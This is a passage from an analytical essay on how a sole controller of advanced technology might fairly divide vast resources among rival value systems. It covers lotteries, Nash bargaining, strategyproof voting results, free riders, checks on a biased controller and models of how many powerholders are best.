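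Home's claim to 1 unit looks much more like the claim to the life-saving medicine. Ninety people need that unit for a decent life, whereas Growth or Shrine would lose a hundredth of what they want without it. If the comparison holds, a draw that puts Home's unit at risk is unfair even though everyone has the same chance of winning.

In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because doing so achieves so much more good. Similarly, a controller could accept that a lottery is fair and still prefer an agreement that does much more good.

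### Cruel winners and sore losers

Suppose again that a 101st person joins the three-view case and wants as much suffering as possible. This person has about a 1 per cent chance of controlling everything if there is one draw among people, and a 25 per cent chance if the draw is among views.

Equal shares per person would instead guarantee the sadist about 1 per cent of the resources. The expected amount of suffering is the same, so the choice depends on attitudes to risk. Someone who finds any deliberate creation of suffering intolerable might prefer the single draw, which has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it, while someone who mainly fears a universe full of suffering would prefer the shares. If each of the 100 units were allocated by a separate draw among people, the sadist would have a 63 per cent chance of winning at least one.

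A harmless winner can also waste a great deal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that the best available choice can be better than a random dictatorship by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, suppose 100 satiable views need 1 unit each. Dividing 100 units equally among them gives every view a score of 1, while drawing one view to control all the units gives each an expected score of 0.01. The gap grows with the number of views, as long as there are enough resources to satisfy them all.

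People may also accept a draw beforehand but resent the result. In a single draw among people, Growth's adherents lose 94 per cent of the time, and they then have nothing left to lose by resisting. A secure controller could enforce the result at first, but perhaps not in distant galaxies centuries later.

Rivals may even prefer that nobody wins. Piller gives the examples of children who would rather miss a family outing than see a sibling win the draw to choose it, and of competing states that would rather neither got a prestigious project. If Growth and Shrine had this preference, they would rather leave galaxies unused than hold a lottery for them.

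People's support for a lottery also depends on what they expect to get without it. In an experiment with real money that Heitzig helped run, a sizeable fraction of participants preferred a voting method that involved chance to plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority methods. Home's ninety adherents would probably choose a vote too, because it would guarantee them what they could lose in a draw.

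### Agreements that beat the draw

Before the draw takes place, the parties can usually find an agreement that all of them prefer to it. In *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, de Clippel (2004) proves that, under certain conditions, Nash's solution gives each party at least as much as it could expect from an equal-odds draw for dictator. He sees inefficiency as the only reason to amend the draw. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also improves on the draw for everyone.

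The three-view case doesn't meet de Clippel's conditions, because Home's score abruptly stops rising at 1 unit. The result still holds, since all three views score higher under Nash's formula than in a draw among views.

A controller could use the draw to encourage such agreements. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose that each voter submit two secret ballots, one naming a compromise and the other a favourite. If every voter names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise the controller draws one of the favourite ballots, and the option on it wins.

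In one example, six of ten people favour the status quo, four favour a motion to change it, and all ten like an amended motion almost as much as their favourite. If failed talks leave the status quo in place or lead to a majority vote, the six do best to block the amended motion. But if failed talks lead to a random draw, blocking gives them only a 60 per cent chance of the status quo and a 40 per cent chance of the original motion, so they do better to accept the amended one.

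Heitzig and Simmons prove that this works quite generally when voters know each other's preferences and at least one option is better than the draw for everyone. The only stable plans, meaning those that no group of voters would want to abandon, then end in an option that everyone likes at least as much as the draw. In the three-view case, giving Home 1 unit, Growth 59.4 and Shrine 39.6 would be such an option.

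Requiring unanimity gives a lot of power to anyone who refuses. The sadist expects about a hundredth of everything from the draw and would block any compromise that offered less. In another version of the method, voters say how much support a compromise needs before they will join it. The controller then draws one ballot. If that voter belongs to the largest group whose conditions are all met, the voter's preferred compromise wins. Otherwise, the voter's favourite option wins. A lone sadist could no longer block the compromise for everyone else, but would still have about a 1 per cent chance of winning everything. Heitzig and Simmons suggest that requiring a small minimum level of support for each option could screen out dangerous ones, though this would also exclude a harmless view with a single adherent.

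Partial agreement works better when voters have more options. In one set of simulations, Heitzig and Simmons placed 1,000 voters and various options at random points on a line, and voters preferred options close to them. With three options, the most widely acceptable compromise attracted 71 per cent of voters on average, and the resulting lottery achieved 27 per cent of the possible gain in total satisfaction over a plain draw. With 24 options, these figures rose to 92 and 76 per cent. A controller whose AI could devise many compromises would therefore have less need to leave the outcome to chance.

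### Rigged draws

A controller that wants a particular winner can cheat and still appear fair. *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone 2009) argues that a just lottery requires fair treatment as well as fair and efficient outcomes, and that fair treatment shows only in the intentions of whoever runs the lottery. If Growth wins a single draw with a 6 per cent chance, outsiders can't tell luck from fraud. Holding a separate draw for each of 100 units makes large frauds easier to detect, because Growth would win 20 or more units in only about one in 500,000 honest lotteries.

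The controller could also repeat the draw in secret and publish only the result it likes. With 20 attempts, it would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one Growth win. Or it could claim that an existing accident, such as who owned the most computers when it took power, was already a kind of lottery. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that a deliberately constructed lottery can be better than a "natural" one that people suspect of bias.

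Public randomness guards against both tricks because nobody controls the winning number and everyone can check how it was produced. Before the draw, the controller publishes a list of entrants numbered from 0 to 99, the resources at stake and the rule for picking the winner. Home, Growth and Shrine each seal a number from 0 to 99 in an envelope. They open the envelopes in public and add the numbers, and the last two digits of the total identify the winner. If the numbers are 41, 87 and 5, the total is 133 and entrant 33 wins. As long as one group picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the others have sealed theirs, every entrant has the same chance of winning, even if the other two groups conspire.

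The group that opens its envelope last has an advantage, because it can work out the result before anyone else. Suppose Shrine opens last, sees that it has lost and refuses to reveal its number. If the controller then reruns the lottery, Shrine's chance of winning rises from 4 to almost 8 per cent. Independent custodians would prevent this by holding the sealed envelopes and opening them all at a fixed time. The controller could also take the number from a future natural event that many people can measure, such as radio noise from a particular star at an announced time.

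These safeguards are weaker against a sole controller than against an ordinary cheat. The controller's technology might let it read sealed numbers or tamper with other people's instruments, so outsiders would need equipment it couldn't reach. Public randomness also doesn't stop the controller from choosing the entrants and odds to suit itself. Renaissance Florence chose officials by drawing names from a bag, but a secret committee decided whose names went in. A controller that favoured Shrine could raise Shrine's chance from 4 to 33 per cent by entering views instead of people in an otherwise honest draw.

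## Learning what people want when they have reason to mislead

Equal shares per person require only a list of names. Every other rule requires some information about what people want, and much of it has to come from people who can gain by distorting it. A random dictator lottery requires little, because the controller only has to learn the winner's favourite use of the resources. Equal shares per value system require the controller to know which views exist and how they differ. A Nash bargain or a parliament requires the controller to know how much each party values every outcome on offer, including compromises nobody has tried.

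Economists call a rule strategyproof, or truthful, if nobody can do better by misstating their preferences, whatever other people report. This standard is demanding because a rule fails it if even one person could gain by lying in one possible situation.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

If two of Charlotte's supporters had pretended to prefer Michelle, she would have beaten Tideman in his school election. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule has this weakness. Their result covers rules that let voters rank the options in any order and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one particular voter always gets their favourite of those options, or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

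Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that chance helps only a little in getting people to vote truthfully. One truthful method is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. A controller could also toss a coin to choose between these methods. Gibbard proved that all truthful methods based on rankings without ties are mixtures of two kinds: those in which only one person's ballot counts, and those in which only two fixed options can win.

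If, in addition, there are at least three options and the rule must never choose an option that everyone ranks below another, the only truthful rules are random dictatorships, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome alone. Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that these chances must be equal if the rule must also treat all voters alike.

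Letting people report how much they value each option, instead of only ranking the options, doesn't help either. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that when there are at least three options, each person has a single favourite, and the rule always picks an option if it is everyone's favourite, the rule is truthful if and only if it is a random dictatorship. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof.

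Dutta and colleagues also show how much a random dictatorship can waste. If a thousand people each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, that second choice has no chance of winning, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. To prevent such waste, a controller could require that no other lottery would be better for everyone. But Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, the only rule that meets this requirement and gives people no reason to lie is one that makes a fixed person the dictator.

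A controller could settle for a rule that is truthful only for people with certain preferences. Lederer studies a lottery that picks an option for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise picks a voter at random and chooses their favourite. Nobody gains by lying under this rule if everyone likes their favourite much more than their second choice. But if some people may be almost indifferent between their top two options, no truthful and efficient rule can guarantee an option a probability much higher than its share of first-choice votes. Truthfulness therefore requires the most randomness when good compromises exist, which is also when choosing at random loses the most value.

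A further problem arises when people, like Home's adherents, have several divisions tied for favourite. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, shows that no version of the random dictator lottery that allows such ties is always both efficient and truthful.

### When honesty costs nothing

The voting theorems assume that people may have any preferences over the options. Truthfulness is easier to achieve when people care only about their own share of a division, as many do. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) describes the easiest case, in which there is one divisible resource and each person has an ideal amount and likes a share less the further it is from that amount. Some efficient rules then give no one a reason to lie and leave everyone at least as well off as an equal division would.

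The three-view case is close to this. Suppose the controller asks each view's adherents how much they can use, starts from equal shares and divides any surplus equally among the groups that want more. Home's adherents ask for 1 unit, which leaves 49.5 each for Growth's and Shrine's. The Nash bargain between views gives the same division, but here the controller needs only one number from each group. Growth's and Shrine's adherents can't gain by asking for less than they want, and Home's can't gain by asking for more than they need. But if Home's adherents could sell their surplus, they would ask for a full third.

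With general preferences, however, the same paper proves that no rule is efficient, truthful and at least as good for everyone as equal division. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) finds a similar problem when two people divide a resource and some parts of it suit one person better than the other. Each person has a balanced cut, the point that splits the resource into two parts of equal value to them. A truthful and efficient rule that ensures neither person envies the other's share exists if the possible preferences include at most two different balanced cuts, but not if they include more. Knowing a good deal about the parties beforehand can therefore make such a rule possible, but the controller still has to obtain that knowledge.

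A party can gain by misreporting what it wants, as the earlier example of two regions shows. With honest reports, Nash's formula gives Growth the nearer region and Shrine the farther one, and both score 0.9. If Growth's adherents falsely claim that the farther region holds four-fifths of what they want, the formula gives them all of the nearer region and 37.5 per cent of the farther one. Their true score rises to 0.94, while Shrine's falls to 0.56.

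### Free riders

People have a different reason to lie about shared goods, because everyone who values such a good benefits from it whether or not they admit to wanting it. Suppose two people have 100 units between them, and each unit can go to person 1's private good or to a shared good. A unit of the private good is worth 1 to person 1 and nothing to person 2, while a unit of the shared good is worth 0.8 to person 1 and 1.2 to person 2. If x units go to the shared good, person 1 scores 100 − 0.2x and person 2 scores 1.2x. The product of the scores rises until x = 100, so Nash's formula puts everything into the shared good.

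If person 1 denies valuing the shared good at all, the formula maximises (100 − x) × 1.2x instead, and the split is 50–50. Person 1 then receives 50 units of the private good and still gets 40 points of value from the shared one.

| Person 1's report | Units for the shared good | Person 1's true score | Person 2's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 0.8 per unit | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| "It is worth nothing to me" | 50 | 90 | 60 |
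| "Each unit harms me as much as a private unit helps" | 25 | 95 | 30 |

Person 1 gains 10 points from the simple denial, and person 2 loses 60. Person 1 gains even more by claiming to be harmed. A controller could refuse to count any claim of harm, but it would then ignore people who really did find the shared good abhorrent. Small lies achieve nothing in this example, because the controller still puts all 100 units into the shared good if the reported value is 0.5 or more.

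With more people and more projects, the conflict is general. Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, study how to divide a budget among public projects when each person simply approves or disapproves of each project and wants as much money as possible to go to the approved ones. They prove that with at least four projects and six people, no rule can have all three of these properties:

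- It is efficient (Pareto-optimal).
- It is truthful.
- It gives everyone a positive share, meaning that at least some money goes to a project they approve.

The third condition is very easy to meet, since a single dollar would be enough. The conflict remains even if the truthfulness condition is much weaker than usual and only requires the rule to prevent lies that would direct the entire budget to projects the liar approves of.

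An example from Brandt and colleagues shows how three well-known rules each fail in one respect. In it, five people contribute 1 unit each. One approves projects A and C, one A and D, one B and C, one B and D, and the last only A.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the project with the most approvals | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Two people get nothing |
| Spend each person's unit on the most popular of their own projects | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Wasteful |
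| Nash's formula | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | People can gain by lying |

The second rule is wasteful because moving the money from C and D to A and B, half a unit each, would help the person who approves only A and hurt nobody. Under Nash's formula, the person who approves A and C can gain by hiding their approval of A. Other people keep A funded, so the total spent on A and C rises from 3 units to about 3.3.

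Under Nash's formula, nobody can more than double their score by lying, as Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. Nor can a group coordinate its lies so that every member's score more than doubles. The result covers all concave preferences, where each extra unit of resources is worth no more than the one before. All three views qualify, but a Shrine view that needed a single monument of at least 60 units would not.

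Aziz and colleagues also show that no efficient rule can improve on this limit if it treats all people alike and all projects alike, gives each group's projects at least a proportional share, and meets one further technical condition. By comparison, under a rule that helps the worst-off person first, a liar can multiply their score by a factor that grows with the number of options. Under Nash's formula, someone could gain by lying in almost every simulated case, but never by much.

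This is reassuring about the incentive to lie, but it doesn't limit the harm that lying does to others. Among the million galaxy owners, one liar gains only about 0.1 per cent, but if everyone lies, the whole benefit of the shared good disappears. A controller could reasonably hope that few people would lie for such a small gain, especially if lying well took effort or felt shameful. It should worry more about AI advisers that could effortlessly find the best lie for each of a million clients.

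Lying is also different from refusing to take part. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) shows that Nash's formula gives people good reason to pay into a common pool. This matters if some claimants have their own resources and the controller wants them to contribute.

### Withholding resources to reward honesty

A controller can make honest reporting each party's best strategy if it is willing to leave some resources unused. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, propose the Partial Allocation mechanism. The controller first calculates the Nash bargain from everyone's reports, then recalculates it without each party in turn to measure how much that party's presence reduces the others' values. Each party keeps only a fraction of its share from the original bargain. With equal weights, this fraction is the product of the other parties' values when the party takes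 part, divided by the same product when it is absent.

The method works because each party ends up with its own value multiplied by the others' reported values, divided by a number it can't influence. The controller chooses the division that maximises this product according to the reported values, so a party does best by reporting its own values honestly.

In the example with two regions, each side would score 1 alone and scores 0.9 when both take part, so each keeps nine-tenths of its preferred region and scores 0.81. If Growth's adherents tell the same lie as before, Shrine is left with only 56 per cent of what it would have had without them. Growth's adherents therefore keep only 56 per cent of the larger share they obtained by lying, and their true score falls to 0.53.

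Cole and colleagues prove that every party gets at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what it would have received in a Nash bargain based on honest reports. The guarantee rises to one half with two equal parties and 44 per cent with three. If each party's values simply add up across resources, nobody prefers anyone else's final share to their own. No truthful method can guarantee everyone more than three-quarters of their Nash share with two parties, and this limit falls towards one half as the number of parties grows.

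The loss is largest when the parties want exactly the same thing. Suppose the controller gives Home its 1 unit and applies the mechanism to the other 99. Growth and Shrine each keep half of their 49.5 units, and the average over views is 0.498. Equal shares per value system achieve 0.556, and no party can gain by lying under them either, because the units are identical. The mechanism is worth using only when resources differ enough for the parties to gain from matching them to preferences.

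The mechanism has other limits. The proof assumes that each party cares only about its own share and that a party's value doubles when everything it receives doubles, so it doesn't cover satiable views like Home. In the free-rider example, the controller can't withhold the shared good from person 1 alone. Forethought points out that this is true of all moral public goods, because everyone who wanted such a good benefits once it exists. The method therefore fails in cases where coordination offers some of the largest gains.

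The controller must also be able to leave the withheld resources unused. After the division, every party would like to share them out, and if the parties expect the controller to give in, they may again benefit from lying. If the controller keeps the withheld resources for itself, it gains whenever the parties' interests conflict and so has a reason to exaggerate those conflicts.

### Inferring values instead of asking

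A controller with very capable AI might be able to estimate people's values without asking them, by studying records of what they have bought, written, voted for and given away. If the records date from before anyone expected a division, nobody could have falsified them to gain from it.

People can still mislead a controller that estimates their values from future behaviour, because they can change how they behave. Person 1 could stop donating to the shared good and start criticising it in public. This would be harder than lying on a questionnaire, because person 1 would have to act for years as if they didn't care about the good. Since the gains from lying under Nash's formula are usually small, the difficulty might deter most people.

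AI developers already face a version of this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's choices between possible outputs. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) find that existing methods for combining diverse preferences let people who want to steer the model gain by misreporting what they prefer. With one such method, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one person disagrees with everybody else and pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The training method gives this false preference a great deal of influence.

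Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that if a method ensures no one can gain by lying, the average benefit among k people may be as little as 1/k of the best possible, however much data the method has. Their own method doesn't guarantee this kind of truthfulness. It estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. One person who exaggerates can't move a median far. Under some further assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each person provides more data, and the result approaches the best possible as the number of people and the amount of data both increase.

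A controller couldn't use this method directly to divide resources. The method assumes that the model's behaviour can vary freely on each feature, but a unit spent on monuments can't also be spent on creating new lives. Medians also ignore minorities. In the three-view case, 96 of the 100 people place no value on monuments and 94 place none on creating new lives, so the median value placed on each is zero.

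The Stanford students' AI agents predicted the students' votes only somewhat better than chance, though a controller's AI would presumably do much better. Even so, people's past choices contain little evidence about what they would do with a galaxy. A Home adherent and a Growth adherent may buy the same groceries and vote for the same party, and differ only over resources that neither has owned. An AI that relied on ordinary behaviour would probably underestimate linear wants, because few people have been rich enough to act on them.

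Errors also do more damage to rare views. Suppose an AI correctly identifies 95 per cent of Shrine adherents and wrongly labels 5 per cent of everyone else as adherents. Among the 100 people, it would identify about 3.8 of the four real adherents and mislabel about 4.8 of the other 96. More than half of those speaking for Shrine would then be people the AI had mislabelled.

An AI can sometimes recommend the right division despite considerable error in its estimates. In the free-rider example, it would still do so if it estimated person 1's value for the shared good at 0.5 instead of 0.8. The controller could also ask people what they want, compare their answers with the AI's estimates and investigate large differences. Suppose a liar in the free-rider example has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, after which the controller restores the honest division and imposes a fine. If the fine is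 worth more than 10 points, lying loses points on average. However, the controller would sometimes fine honest people whose values had changed or whom the AI had misunderstood.

### Changing one's own values

Forethought suggests that advanced technology might let people modify themselves so that they no longer value a moral public good. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't catch them, because their reports would be honest. If person 1 did this in the free-rider example, their report would lead to the 50–50 split, which would be worth 90 instead of 80 by their original values.

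A person who changes their values gains, by their original standards, only if their later self will use the resources in ways their earlier self would like. A Home adherent would gain nothing by coming to want ever more galaxies, because their earlier self didn't want them. Person 1 gains because both selves want the private good. Shrine's adherents could likewise train themselves to dislike inhabited monuments and so obtain more traditional ones.

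Truthful rules also remove the incentive to change one's own values. If person 1 can't gain by pretending to have different values, person 1 can't gain by acquiring them either, because the controller would make the same division in both cases. This protects equal shares per person, the random dictator lottery and the Partial Allocation mechanism, within the limits of each, but not Nash's formula. If the million galaxy owners all stopped caring about the shared good to reduce their contributions, nobody would be left to regret its loss, and an average based on their new values wouldn't reflect that loss.

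The controller could count only the values that people held before it announced the rule. Like an early cut-off date for the list of claimants, this would ignore what people learn afterwards. Someone who changes their mind after long reflection may have better reasons for their new view than for their old one. The controller could look more closely at changes that increase a person's share, but it would then suspect sincere converts to a linear view as much as cheats.

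A reasonable compromise would be to base decisions about shared goods on the values people held at an early date, because that is where they would gain the most from selfishly changing their values. People could then use their own shares however they later think right. Even this would be hard to apply to children and newly created digital minds, because their parents or creators choose many of their values.

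### Manipulation by the controller

A controller that claims to be impartial can mislead people more effectively than the claimants can, because it chooses the rule and interprets the evidence. If it already knows what everyone wants, it can calculate the result of every rule and then find principled reasons for the one it prefers. All four versions of the Nash bargain below give Home its 1 unit, leave nothing idle and reach the maximum average over views, 0.663.

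| Version of the bargain | Growth gets | Shrine gets |
|---|---|---|
| Between value systems, with Growth listed as two doctrines | 66 | 33 |
| Between people | 59.4 | 39.6 |
| Between value systems | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Between value systems, with an imagined balance of power as the fallback | 34.5 | 64.5 |

A controller that secretly favoured Growth could argue that people matter more than doctrines, while one that secretly favoured Shrine could argue that a fair bargain should respect what each side would have achieved in a world of many powers. Shrine's share almost doubles from the top row to the bottom one, and there are respectable arguments for each choice.

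The controller can also keep the same rule but change its account of what people want. Suppose it announces that Shrine's adherents, if they thought more carefully about their faith, would be content with a single magnificent monument that uses 1 unit. The Nash bargain between views then gives Home 1 unit, Shrine 1 and Growth 98. By the controller's figures, the average score across views is 0.993, which is almost perfect. By Shrine's real values, Shrine scores 0.01 and the average is 0.663.

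Any procedure that lets the controller correct false reports also lets it override true ones, and worries about dishonest claimants make this abuse harder to detect. If Shrine's adherents protest that they really want endless monuments, the controller can reply that they are exaggerating to get a larger share. Outsiders can't tell from the protest alone which side is lying.

The controller could even change people's values to fit its interpretation of them. An AI that talks to Shrine's adherents every day for ten years might gradually persuade them to want less. Their reports would then be honest and the calculation correct, but the controller would still have decided the result. Preventing this would require a record of people's values from before the controller began to influence them, or advisers that the controller doesn't run.

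### What outsiders could check

The order of events matters most, because a controller that publishes the full rule before collecting anyone's preferences has less opportunity to choose a rule for the results it would give. The published rule would have to include the list of parties, their weights and the fallback point, since changing any of these can shift dozens of units. The commitment is less convincing if the controller's AI could already predict what people would report. In that case, the controller could publish a shortlist of defensible rules and pick one by public draw, although it would still control the shortlist.

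The reports should stay sealed until everyone has submitted theirs. Aziz and colleagues note that a liar may need to learn other people's preferences to find a useful lie, and that the effort may outweigh the gain. After the deadline, the controller could publish everything so that anyone with a computer could repeat the calculation.

Outsiders could also run two tests for bias in the published procedure, though neither would reveal false inputs. They could swap the names of Growth and Shrine throughout the inputs and check whether the two shares swap as well. They could also calculate the results of similar rules and see whether the controller picked the one most generous to a particular view.

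The inputs can be checked only if each group sees what the controller believes about it. Few people could assess a table of utilities, but they could answer concrete questions, such as whether they would accept 60 units of inhabited monuments in place of 50 ordinary ones. The controller would seal its predictions, the adherents would answer in private, and independent observers would compare the two. The pattern of errors would be more informative than their number. If 16 of 20 errors about Shrine made it look easier to satisfy, bias would be a likely explanation, because if errors were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would fall in that direction only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

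A group that wanted to discredit the controller could answer these questions falsely, so observers would need their own evidence, such as what the group wrote and did before the controller took power. They would also need AI systems that could analyse this evidence and that the controller had neither built nor altered. A sole controller may have the only AI systems capable of this, in which case outsiders could check the arithmetic of the division but would have to trust much of the controller's account of people's values.

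## How much of the attainable value each rule captures

If the controller thinks that Home, Growth and Shrine are equally likely to be the right view, a rule's average over the three views is the fraction of attainable value that the controller should expect the rule to capture.

### The rules compared

The figures for the lotteries are expected values.

| Rule | Home | Growth | Shrine | Units idle | Average over views |
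|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home imposed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0.33 |
| Growth imposed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Single draw among people | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 89.1 | 0.33 |
| Single draw among views | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33 | 0.33 |
| Equal shares per person | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 89 | 0.37 |
| Equal shares per value system | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 32.3 | 0.56 |
| Nash bargain between people | 1 | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.66 |
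| Nash bargain between value systems | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.66 |

A moral parliament that reaches a deal with everyone also gets 0.66.

The rules that satisfy Home differ in their averages because they leave different amounts of resources idle. Each idle unit could have added 0.01 to the score of Growth or Shrine, so leaving it idle lowers the average by a third of that. The rule of equal shares per person leaves 89 units idle, which lowers its average by 0.297 and accounts for the whole gap between it and the Nash bargain.

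A Growth ruler uses every unit, including the one that Home needs. That unit would be worth a full point to Home but is worth only 0.01 to Growth, so 0.99 points are lost. A Home ruler loses the same amount by leaving 99 units unused. A single draw therefore always loses 0.99 points, whichever value system is chosen.

No rule can get past 0.66 because Growth and Shrine conflict. In general, with s satiable views that need almost nothing and l linear views that conflict completely, the best possible average is (s + 1)/(s + l). This limit is 0.2 with one satiable view and nine linear ones, and almost 1 with nine satiable views and one linear one. The mix of views can therefore matter more than the choice of rule.

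The ranking also depends on nobody trading afterwards. If Home's adherents traded away all their spare units, both kinds of equal shares would match the Nash bargain. A single draw still would not match it, because Home's adherents would have nothing to trade if they lost the draw.

### When every view is linear

Suppose Home's adherents start to want as many Earth-like planets as possible, and these planets are of no use to Growth or Shrine. All three views are then linear and incompatible, so every rule that uses all the resources produces a total score of 1 and an average of 0.33, and the choice among these rules affects only how the total is divided. Equal shares per person, a Nash bargain between people and a single draw among people all give Home 0.90, Growth 0.06 and Shrine 0.04. The versions of these rules that count value systems instead of people give each view 0.33.

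A rule can do better in this situation only by giving more to the views more likely to be right. If the controller thinks Home is 10 per cent likely to be right and the other two views 45 per cent each, equal shares per person capture an expected 0.135 of the attainable value, equal shares per value system capture 0.33, and imposing Growth captures 0.45. If Home is the most likely view, equal shares per person do better than equal shares per value system.

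This result fails if the linear views share even a weak common aim. In the $100 trillion model of moral public goods, Forethought assumes that each person values copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good, so the shared good is worth funding only if at least five billion people take part. A lower ratio would require fewer people.

In its piece on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that people value a shared good somewhere between one millionth as much as their private projects and just as much, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. A group of N people gains from funding the good if each person values it at least 1/N as much as their private projects. On this guess, 100 people have a one-in-three chance of gaining, 10,000 have a two-in-three chance, and a million are almost certain to gain, so adding more people achieves little. Much weaker preferences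 seem less plausible to Forethought because people might not be able to tell them apart from having no preference.

A lone ruler might also fund shared goods because of an unusual argument called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The premise is that the universe or multiverse contains many agents who reason in similar ways but can't affect one another. A ruler's choice to fund the shared good is then evidence that similar agents elsewhere will fund it too. Forethought compares how many of these agents want the shared good with how many want the ruler's private project. If a million times as many want the shared good, a ruler who values it at only a thousandth of the private project still has reason to fund it. The number of people who hold power on Earth would then matter much less, but only if the ruler accepted this contested way of making decisions.

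### When the right view is rare or missing

Suppose that the right view is linear and that one person in a million holds it. Giving each person an equal share then captures a millionth of the attainable value. Giving everything to one person chosen at random has the same expected value, since the view has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. Giving each value system an equal share captures a thousandth if there are 1,000 systems. That advantage disappears if the number of systems reaches a million, which could happen if claimants can register invented doctrines.

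Under a Nash bargain between people, the result depends on how many other people have linear wants. A rough guess by Moorhouse and MacAskill implies that about one person in ten will. The right view would then get about ten parts in a million, ten times as much as under equal shares per person. Growth also gained almost tenfold in the three-view case because that case happens to have the same proportion of linear adherents. Bargaining greatly increases a rare linear view's share in relative terms, but the view may still end up with almost nothing.

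Rarity matters much less if the right view is satiable, because even a single adherent's equal share would probably be enough for modest wants. That share would be at least 100 million stars on the low estimate of how many are within reach.

If nobody holds the right view, every rule divides the resources among mistaken views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people might still produce a near-best future by accident. Humanity has had this sort of luck before, becoming vastly richer although few people were trying to enrich the whole world. Almost any ambitious project also requires knowledge and engineering, which might be valuable in themselves.

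They doubt that this is enough. Someone who loves books for their own sake will probably end up with far more of them than someone who only wants to be well read. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create good lives that bring them no benefit, and it may give them reason to create bad ones, such as those of miserable digital servants.

If no one yet holds the right view, a controller could still give it resources by weighting views by credence, or could divide resources among people who might discover it later. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would be "superreflectors", who would have AI systems invent and examine millions of value systems. Even at the lowest rate, a random group of 10,000 recipients would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one.

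### How many recipients are enough

Forethought's 2026 model of moral diversity treats rarity more systematically. It asks how many people should hold power if the right view is linear and uncommon. The easygoers leave the distant galaxies to the bodhisattvas, who hold the right view, and to their rivals. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources on average, the fraction of attainable value captured is

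B/(R + B)

Suppose each powerholder has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. With N powerholders, the expected fraction is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies. When N is small, adding a person raises the chance of including a bodhisattva. Once N is large, the term is close to 1, and adding people makes the result more predictable without raising the average.

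Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses: the share of people who would be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good (0.1 to 50 per cent), the share of those who would reflect in the right way (10 to 50 per cent), and the share of those who would have started from the right intuitions (1 to 100 per cent). The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Rivals may be about as rare, since they also have to care about distant galaxies.

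The model also includes "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value of the future to zero, for example by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. The table uses a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both bodhisattvas and rivals. The last column adds destroyers at a rate of 1 in a million, within Forethought's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

| Powerholders | Expected fraction captured | With destroyers |
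|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Across Forethought's range of guesses, if there are no destroyers and rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, the gains from adding powerholders level off once there are about 100,000 to a million. If rivals are much more common, the gains level off sooner and at a lower value. If there are destroyers, adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000, but Forethought gives this result less weight because it thinks one person probably couldn't do so much damage.

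Other benefits level off at different numbers of powerholders. Most of the gain from having equals who challenge each other's moral views comes from the first 10 to 100. The benefit of having people who champion rare values grows up to about 10,000 powerholders, and the benefit from moral public goods grows up to about a million. Overall, Forethought puts the best number at 10,000 to a million.

These figures depend heavily on guesses that nobody can check, as Forethought acknowledges. The model assumes that the right view is linear and that powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from everyone alive. Members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike than that. The model also leaves out fairness and the likelihood that the ways people concentrate power favour bad rulers. Forethought thinks the true best number is probably above its range.

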